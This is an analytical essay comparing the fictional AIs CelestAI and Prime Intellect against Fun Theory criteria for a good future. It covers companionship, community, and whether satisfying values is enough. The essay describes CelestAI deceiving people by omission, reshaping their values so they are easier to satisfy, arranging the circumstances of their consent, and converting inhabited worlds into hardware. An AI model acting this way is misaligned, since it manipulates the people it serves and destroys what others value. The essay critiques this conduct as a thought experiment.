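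CelestAI's instruction contains nothing like this caution. CelestAI predicts people constantly, and it fills shards with whatever ponies will satisfy the humans in them. If a background pony who sells apples once a year is a person, her life may have very little in it. If Light Sparks grew tired of Butterscotch, CelestAI could give her another friend or, with her consent, change her so that she didn't mind. Iceman's remark that CelestAI values created ponies as much as humans suggests that it would at least try to keep her happy. The verthandi whom men reject have less protection, because their maker is dead. Yudkowsky said in the comments that they move on, and he asked readers to have some sympathy for a woman born five minutes ago into that situation.

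### Does a perfect fit spoil a friendship?

Even if Butterscotch is a person, she was still designed for her partner. One commenter on *Failed Utopia #4-2* said that this alone would ruin a relationship for him, because he would know that even an intelligent, independent partner had been made independent to suit his tastes. Another reader had asked whether such women had any interests besides their men, and somebody answered that your own verthandi presumably would, because you would want her to. If so, nothing a designed partner did could show that she was more than what he wanted.

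On the other hand, nobody chooses what they are like. Genes and upbringing produced Helen's personality, and her lack of choice doesn't make Stephen love her less. A second commenter suggested that the design could make each partner the best possible match for the other. CelestAI may already be doing this if it cares equally about both ponies' values.

It seems more useful to ask what a companion's affection depends on. If Light Sparks became cruel, a real friend would object and eventually leave. Perhaps Butterscotch would too, but the story doesn't show him treating her badly for long enough to find out. She has some reason to like him, because he defended her against bullies, although CelestAI ran the game and presumably supplied the bullies. But if CelestAI made her to adore him however he behaved, he can't learn anything about himself from her affection, and he couldn't lose it or deserve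 it. A spell that gets easier whenever he fails to learn it has the same problem.

A perfect fit also removes much of the work of getting to know someone. People who live together learn to put up with habits they would never have chosen, and sometimes they come to like them. CelestAI could design a pony with a few annoying habits for Light Sparks to get used to, if he would value that, but those habits would also be tailored to him. He would probably still enjoy the pony's company, and she would enjoy his, so a perfect fit needn't make a friendship worthless. The greater loss is what happens to everyone he doesn't fit.

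In *Interpersonal Entanglement*, Yudkowsky imagines men taking the east side of the galaxy and women the west, with partners optimized for them, and finds this sad. Equestria divides people much more finely, into shards. Light Sparks can still visit Dark Roast's coffee shop when it connects to his shard, but he has no practical reason to, because other ponies can serve him coffee and will probably laugh at more of his jokes. If someone he knew on Earth became difficult, he could let the friendship lapse without being lonely. After a few centuries, former humans might hardly deal with each other.

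Yudkowsky wants humanity to stay together for now, but says he can't quite argue that this should bind people who don't want it. A reader in the later thread *[SEQ RERUN] Interpersonal Entanglement* thought that people are good at recognizing good things but bad at getting the proportions right, and so could end up missing an important kind of experience. That gives Light Sparks a reason, but not an obligation, to keep visiting the coffee shop.

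Equestria meets the requirement that companions have real minds, assuming Butterscotch's network does what it appears to do, but it clearly breaks the rule against made-to-order partners.

### Standing out, and helping somebody

Companions can also matter as a community. In *Dunbar's number*, a retrospective on his own research, Dunbar describes plotting primates' group sizes against their brain sizes. From the graph, he predicted groups of 150 for humans. That seemed low to him, so he looked up hunter-gatherer communities and found that they were almost exactly that size. In *Dunbar's Function*, Yudkowsky argues that we live in a world much too large for minds like ours, where an employee of a big company may never meet the person in charge. *31 Laws of Fun* adds that the media show us exceptionally rich and beautiful people as if they lived next door, and that few of us get to be the best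 at anything.

The "function" in his title refers to how a suitable group size depends on the mind. People with larger brains could keep track of more friends, and a summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Dunbar's Function* includes the hope that all sentient beings might one day form one real community. Until then, the obvious remedy is smaller groups.

A shard is small enough that everybody in it can know Light Sparks, and he may well be its best magician. But CelestAI decides how good the other magicians are, whereas nobody chose the rivals of the best archer in a band of fifty hunters to be worse than him. This hardly matters if Light Sparks only wants to be useful to his neighbours, but if he wants to be good compared with others, he would do better to ask how he ranks outside his shard.

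Under Law 30, people should have something to care about besides themselves, and Yudkowsky (2009) considers in *Higher Purpose* where they would find it once nobody needs rescuing. He distrusts advising unhappy people to adopt a cause because it will cheer them up. One commenter defended people who do this by comparing them to a drug company, whose drug can work even though the company profits from it. Someone who takes up altruism for pleasure can still come to care about other people. So it doesn't count against a pony if CelestAI steered her towards helping others because helping would make her happy.

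Whether anybody needs the help matters more. CelestAI can solve any problem in Equestria, so if Light Sparks finds a pony in trouble, CelestAI has either allowed the trouble or arranged it. He has helped nobody if the pony isn't a person, and if she is, CelestAI let her suffer to give him a purpose, which is like leaving cancer uncured so that researchers have work. The bullying of Butterscotch is a mild example of this problem.

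But friends can also need each other in gentler ways. A pony might want an honest opinion of her song, a partner for a duet, or somebody to remember her grandmother with. None of this requires a victim, and CelestAI couldn't do it for her without changing what she was asking for. Law 30 mentions friends, family and common projects, and Equestria should be full of them. Equestria probably passes that part of the test, and would pass more clearly if Light Sparks sometimes had to do something he didn't enjoy for a friend.

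### Alone in Cyberspace

Hanna's instruction at least guarantees company, because CelestAI has to satisfy people through friendship. Prime Intellect has no such condition, so someone who asks for a planet with nobody else on it gets one. She can also have the volcano lair, but Prime Intellect can't read her mind and would have to design any companions from her description.

Prime Intellect has also removed nearly every practical reason for people to deal with each other. Nobody needs a farmer, a builder or a nurse. If a man asks for endless stimulation of his pleasure centres, his wife loses him for good, and the Three Laws don't let Prime Intellect weigh her need for him against his request. The First Law protects her from harm, but Prime Intellect evidently doesn't count this loss as harm.

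Lawrence's planet is an extreme case of withdrawal, since hardly anyone completes his Task. People keep attempting it even though they could spend the time in any paradise they like. They want to meet a particular man who might not want to see them, and Prime Intellect can't simply arrange that.

Caroline also needs real companions. She is an exhibitionist, so her sport needs spectators. Prime Intellect could create figures to applaud her, but their admiration would be worthless to her because she cares about her reputation among other Death Jockeys. The Death Jockeys also give her a community small enough to stand out in. In this respect, some people in Cyberspace have solved for themselves the problem that *Dunbar's Function* describes.

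Caroline's friendship with Fred, who killed people before the Change, rests on a contract. He can come as close to killing as Prime Intellect allows, and she gets danger from someone who means to hurt her. Prime Intellect could injure her in any way she specified, but it would only be following her orders, whereas Fred has his own reasons. Neither of them designed the other, and each provides something the machine can't, so by these criteria the relationship is real and even needed. The criteria don't settle whether it is a good relationship, and it isn't obvious how much sympathy is involved.

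AnneMarie's case shows that people in Cyberspace can still affect each other permanently. Caroline hated her enough to destroy her mind, and no machine had arranged the hatred. A world could fully meet the criteria for real minds and entangled lives even if the people in it were terrible to each other. *Sympathetic Minds* partly allows for this, because Yudkowsky says people can switch off their sympathy for anyone they regard as an enemy.

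Cyberspace therefore passes the test of whether companions are real but does badly on whether people need them. The grade for how most inhabitants live together is "not shown", because Williams writes mainly about people who seek out trouble.

The last chapter reverses this. Caroline arrived on Lawrence's planet to accuse him, and they were an unlikely couple. On the empty Earth, they are the only adults alive, and their children will starve if they don't cooperate. They need each other badly, but they have no one else to choose. A village of 150 would suit the criteria better, because it would have enough people for friendship to be voluntary and few enough that everyone would be missed.

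The children raise the same question as the ponies. If Prime Intellect staged the whole life on Earth, as Williams suggests it might have, then it also helped produce the children. They could be puppets, in which case Caroline spent decades loving nobody, or people it created to give two unhappy immortals a reason to live. Their parents would have had no way to tell, and if the children were people, Prime Intellect would owe them something after Caroline woke up.

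## Whether a machine that satisfies values can fail the test

A pony's challenges might be rigged, CelestAI may have made her friends to suit her, and she has little say in where her life is going. A defender of CelestAI could answer all these complaints by saying that if a pony minds any of this, then avoiding it is one of her values, and CelestAI's purpose is to satisfy her values.

### The defense in full

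1. The criteria describe things that people value, such as difficult work, new things to learn, and friends with minds of their own.
2. CelestAI satisfies each person's values as fully as it can.
3. It can read people's minds, so it knows what they value, and it has the power to supply it.
4. Anyone in Equestria who values real challenge, novelty or friendship therefore gets it.
5. Anyone who doesn't value one of these things loses nothing by going without it.
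6. So Equestria passes every criterion that matters to the person living there.

Critics can't easily refute this argument by naming something that Equestria lacks. If they say that learning a spell is worthless unless the pony could have failed, the defender replies that CelestAI must let her fail if she shares that view. They may worry that a human-sized mind would run out of things to learn, but CelestAI can greatly increase a pony's intelligence or memory, and in the story it has done so for some. CelestAI also provides for tastes that don't suit the setting. Hasbro's executive wanted a game that wasn't about killing everything in sight, but some inhabitants fight and kill because they like it. Equestria keeps growing for hundreds of millions of years, and most of its inhabitants show no sign of boredom.

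The argument works only if "satisfy" means giving people what they value, not just making them feel they have it. The story partly supports that reading, because CelestAI gave Butterscotch a mind of her own, which was arguably unnecessary if David's feelings were all that counted.

Even on that reading, step 4 doesn't follow from steps 2 and 3. CelestAI tries to make a person's total satisfaction as high as possible, and a high total can include a zero. It awards ponies points called bits, and Light Sparks wonders at one point whether an epiphany really made him four times as happy as a particularly good round of sex. Suppose CelestAI scored two possible lives for a pony in the same spirit:

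| | Comfort | Achievement | Independence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelestAI manages her life closely | 10 | 9 | 0 | 19 |
| CelestAI mostly leaves her alone | 5 | 7 | 6 | 18 |

CelestAI would choose to manage the pony's life, leaving her no independence even though she values it. The defender can say that the scores reflect how much the pony cares about each thing, so she would make the same choice. But this assumes that values should be added. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that losing a single value, such as boredom, could remove most of what makes the future worth having, which is more like multiplying values than adding them. If the scores are multiplied, the managed life gets 0 and the independent one gets 210. The story doesn't settle whether CelestAI's calculation is closer to adding or multiplying.

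The defense can also fail in five ways that have little to do with arithmetic. Any machine instructed to satisfy people's values would share some of these failures, while others result from the particular way Hanna wrote the program.

### Friendship and ponies

Step 2 is not quite true, because CelestAI satisfies values only through friendship and ponies. The story makes a running joke of CelestAI amending its own sentences to add this condition. If the best life for someone already meets the condition, it makes no difference to her. Otherwise, she gets the best life that does meet it, which can be no better than the best life without the restriction.

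CelestAI can narrow the gap with substitutes, such as plants that taste like meat. It can also get people to agree to change so that their best life is on the shorter list, as it did with Lars.

The condition can also help Equestria meet the criterion about companions, because CelestAI would have to find some kind of friend for a hermit who could stay alone forever in Cyberspace. But if the hermit really wanted to be alone, Equestria would meet the criterion by going against her wishes, and the defender can't count that as satisfying her values.

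This failure is an accident, since Hanna's program includes ponies because a toy company commissioned it. According to the Eldraeverse post, the Transcend, a superintelligence in its own setting, would happily satisfy people through friendship and ponies if that were part of the best solution for them. Hanna could have made the condition optional in the same way. TV Tropes accuses her of tunnel vision because she was wealthy enough to develop whatever AI she thought necessary without the ponies.

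Even a looser definition of "ponies" would have helped, but Iceman's story uses a stricter one. In a joking exchange on LessWrong, one poster argued that CelestAI would let people stay human because the *Equestria Girls* films establish that humans exist in the ponies' universe. Another replied with an apparently invented interview in which the show's creator disowned the films.

In Friendship is Optimal, people must become ponies, but they can still have hard problems, good friends and a long future, and none of Fun Theory's thirty-one laws requires hands. The harm falls mostly on people like Lars, who would never have chosen to become ponies.

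### What people want now and what they would want on reflection

As Hoppy Times, Lars is satisfied with drink, sex and a shard where mares outnumber stallions by nearly a hundred to one. According to step 5, he loses nothing by having no difficult problems, because he doesn't want any. But Fun Theory appeals to what people would want on reflection. If Lars thought about his life for a year, he might wish he wanted more from it. CelestAI has no obvious reason to prompt that reflection unless he already values it.

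CelestAI seems to recognize the difference. According to TV Tropes, it alters people's minds only if they consent aloud or in writing and also want the change at a fundamental level. Lars would have refused an offer to change him when he arrived, so CelestAI apparently gave more weight to some deeper wish than to his stated opinion of ponies. But only CelestAI can tell what a person wants at that level, so nobody else can check its judgment.

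Equestria's badges are a smaller example. Ponies who like that sort of thing can earn one for almost anything, and the badges are only good for bragging. Many people enjoy watching a number go up, but fewer would look back and be glad they had spent a century collecting badges.

The Eldraeverse post objects that CelestAI satisfies values without first checking whether they are sane or ethical. Williams is more pessimistic about human values. He points out that people keep having children and paving over forests although the Earth is already uncomfortably crowded, and he thinks we need superintelligent machines because our value systems can't sanely handle much more. If he is right, a machine that follows those same values could make the problem worse.

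The failure is avoidable, because the instruction could refer to considered values instead. But Lars might reach one conclusion after a year of talking to his old friends and another after a year of talking to CelestAI, and the instruction would have to specify which one counted. The machine might also have to overrule the present Lars, who is enjoying himself. Still, it would be aiming at what matters in Fun Theory.

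### Persuasion before satisfaction

CelestAI usually spends some time influencing people before it satisfies them. It tells David that most attractive women at college chase a minority of "bad boys", and that people have lied to him all his life about girls wanting a nice, sweet guy. The story leaves open whether this is true. CelestAI rarely lies outright because people might stop trusting it. Instead, it relies on exact wording and omission.

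The defense holds up reasonably well in David's case. He was lonely before CelestAI said anything, he wanted a partner, and he got one. CelestAI mainly changed what he believed about his chances on Earth. A reader could object to its methods and still agree that it satisfied a value David already had.

Lars's case is harder. He cared about money and status, and he became furious when CelestAI called him by his pony name at one of its uploading centres. He later came to enjoy being a pony. His contentment shows that CelestAI satisfies his current values, but CelestAI helped to choose those values, which makes step 2 much too easy to meet.

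For the same reason, the hundreds of millions of years without boredom are weak evidence. CelestAI will remove a pony's boredom if she agrees, so the absence of complaints doesn't show whether CelestAI kept finding her new things to learn or removed her need for them.

Whether this failure is necessary depends on which values the machine has to satisfy:

- If it must satisfy whatever values people have at the time, it will often have a reason to give them values that are easier to satisfy. A rule about consent only affects how it goes about this. The fault is built into the instruction.
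- If it must satisfy the values people had before they met it, it gains nothing by changing them. But they could never outgrow anything, since the machine would keep serving tastes they had lost.
- If it may count only the changes that people would have approved in advance, knowing how it would bring them about, they could still grow. Lars's change would probably not qualify.

The third version looks best, although it relies on the machine to judge honestly what people would have approved. Hanna's rules require consent when the change happens, and by then CelestAI has arranged the circumstances.

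### Values about the world outside

Shards work well for private wishes, because two ponies who want different weather can live in different shards. But people also care about things they will never experience. A marine biologist who uploads might want whales to survive on Earth after she leaves, whether or not she ever hears about them again.

The biologist won't get her wish, because CelestAI starts turning the Earth into hardware shortly after the last person outside dies. Iceman's launch notice gives CelestAI's instruction as to "satisfy human values through friendship and ponies". The word "human" explains why the whales' own interests count for nothing, but not why the biologist's wish counts for so little, since she is human and values the whales.

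Perhaps CelestAI treats her wish as satisfied so long as she believes that the whales are alive. In that case, "satisfy" no longer has the meaning that the defense depends on. Or CelestAI may count her wish properly and find that all the other ponies gain more from the extra hardware. This is plausible for the Earth, the nearest supply of material, but less plausible for inhabited planets in other galaxies. CelestAI has enough resources to run Equestria adequately while its probes are still travelling, and by the end of the story it can run every shard many times faster than real time. Sparing a few planets for the ponies who would have wanted them spared would have deprived the others of very little.

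CelestAI does save some of what people cared about. It keeps a copy of all human art, which would satisfy a novelist who wanted her books to survive. But art is something ponies can enjoy inside their shards, while the biologist wanted something to go on existing for its own sake.

People who haven't uploaded also have values. At one uploading centre, a restaurant owner smashes a statue of the pony Pinkie Pie with a frying pan, then threatens Lars with it. In Afghanistan, terrorists attempt suicide bombings against the centres and achieve nothing. A man who wants his town to carry on as before can't have that once the people who kept it running have left for Equestria. CelestAI can offer him only a copy of the town with ponies in it.

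Part of this failure is unavoidable, because no machine can satisfy everybody if one person wants her neighbours to stay and the neighbours want to go. The scale of the destruction is an accident, because Hanna never set a limit on what CelestAI could convert into hardware.

### A wish not to be steered

Some people care how CelestAI makes its decisions, like the worker in Yudkowsky's million-dollar example who doesn't want an AI to guarantee the result. CelestAI could satisfy such a wish only by holding back. But it would hold back because it expected this to satisfy the person, so it may still seem to be steering her.

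The solution to one of Light Sparks's magic puzzles refers to the Konami Code, a sequence of button presses that unlocks hidden advantages in many old video games. The puzzle evidently suits someone who played games on Earth. If he asked for puzzles that nobody had fitted to him, CelestAI could pick at random from all the puzzles humans ever wrote, and let him fail. It would choose this method because he liked it, but his success would still depend on what he did, which seems to be what matters. CelestAI can therefore stay out of part of a person's life if the person wants that more than whatever its help would have brought.

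CelestAI can't satisfy a person's stricter wish that nothing in her life be there because CelestAI judged it would suit her. Even if it left her completely alone, it would do so because it judged that this would suit her. Any machine that satisfies values must fail in the same way, but the failure is probably not serious. Parents sometimes leave a teenager alone because they think it will be good for her, and few people would say that they are running her life by doing so.

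In practice, Light Sparks would have more trouble finding out whether CelestAI had kept its word. It often lets people believe they are outsmarting it when they are doing what it wants. It could also talk him out of the wish, which might be easier than honouring it. These problems weren't inevitable, because Hanna might have included promises that CelestAI couldn't break and that ponies could check. As things stand, the last man on Earth is one of the few people who clearly resist CelestAI, and he has to keep refusing until he dies.

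### Requests that go against values

Iceman's story alludes to Williams's novel. Hanna dreams that CelestAI discovers some basic physical law and immediately becomes omnipotent, much as Prime Intellect does. She then scolds herself for magical thinking, because an AI running on ordinary computer parts is so unlikely to do this. But the defense of CelestAI doesn't work for Prime Intellect, because the two machines differ in a more important way.

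Neither step 2 nor step 3 is true of Prime Intellect. It has no instruction to satisfy people's values, and Lawrence's rule about minds prevents it from finding out what those values are. Instead, it prevents harm and answers requests. The table compares what the two machines do for a woman in their care, leaving aside harm and ponies.

| | She values it | She doesn't value it |
|---|---|---|
| She asks for it | Both machines supply it | Prime Intellect supplies it, but CelestAI can refuse |
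| She doesn't ask for it | CelestAI supplies it, but Prime Intellect doesn't | Neither machine supplies it |

People often ask for things that go against their values. Suppose a man in Cyberspace has spent ten years on a mathematical proof and wants to finish it himself. One bad evening he asks Prime Intellect for the answer. It tells him, and he can no longer find the proof on his own. CelestAI could refuse the same request, and he might be grateful the next day.

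People also value things that they can't get by asking. A woman who has quarrelled with her brother wants him to apologize, but she doesn't want an apology that she ordered from a machine. Someone who asks for a surprise has already spoiled part of it. All Prime Intellect can do for such wishes is leave people alone, whereas CelestAI could put the brother and sister in the same room and wait. (Whether the apology would then be entirely his own is another question.)

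Williams blames Lawrence in particular for the fact that Prime Intellect works from immediate desires. The design would have let Lawrence install something better, so the failure was avoidable.

If Prime Intellect staged the last chapter, as Williams suggests it might have, it has begun to work out what people need rather than what they ask for. The defense of CelestAI would then begin to apply to it, and so would the objections about persuasion and steering. Until then, people have some protection because a machine that doesn't know what they value has no reason to talk them into valuing something easier to provide.

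### Readers and the author

Some readers would accept CelestAI's world, or even welcome it. One LessWrong commenter called it a relatively good outcome and doubted that the most likely outcome would be as good. Another reader wrote in 2025 that although the story is nominally horror, it mainly makes people want to go to pony heaven. The ponies may help readers keep some distance. A third reader remarked that they are strange enough to make the story feel like someone else's wish fulfilment.

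Readers on the other side tend to mention people who never wanted to go. TV Tropes lists reactions that include horror at a machine that could get almost anyone to agree, and at the thought of staying behind while civilization slowly collapsed. A fan song about the story is called "Heaven is Terrifying".

These readers may disagree less than they seem to. The LessWrong commenter was comparing CelestAI with other machines people might build, while many of the horrified readers object to how people reached Equestria and what happened to everyone else. A reader can hold both opinions. The Eldraeverse post describes some of the story's implications as horrifying, but also points out that most humans survive as recognizable descendants of themselves and even have their values satisfied.

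Iceman has withdrawn the story as a forecast. In *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction*, his Fimfiction post of November 2023, he argues that CelestAI came out of a theory in which machines try to maximize utility functions, formulas that score possible outcomes. He says that neither AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, nor the GPT language models have a utility function in the theory's sense. He also denies that AutoGPT, which lets a language model pursue tasks by itself, is an agent in that sense.

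In a comment collected in *All of iceman's Comments + Replies*, he asks for working demonstrations and takes his examples from computer security. People worry little about Rowhammer, a weakness in memory chips, because the few demonstrations of it are slow and impractical, but they worried about Meltdown, a flaw in processors, because it came with a program that could read passwords out of a password manager.

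Iceman's argument is about how the AI systems of 2023 work, so it doesn't affect whether Equestria would be a good place to live. But several of CelestAI's failures happen because it tries to maximize a score. A machine that helped people without maximizing anything would have less reason to make Lars easier to please, or to convert another inhabited planet when the ponies already had enough.
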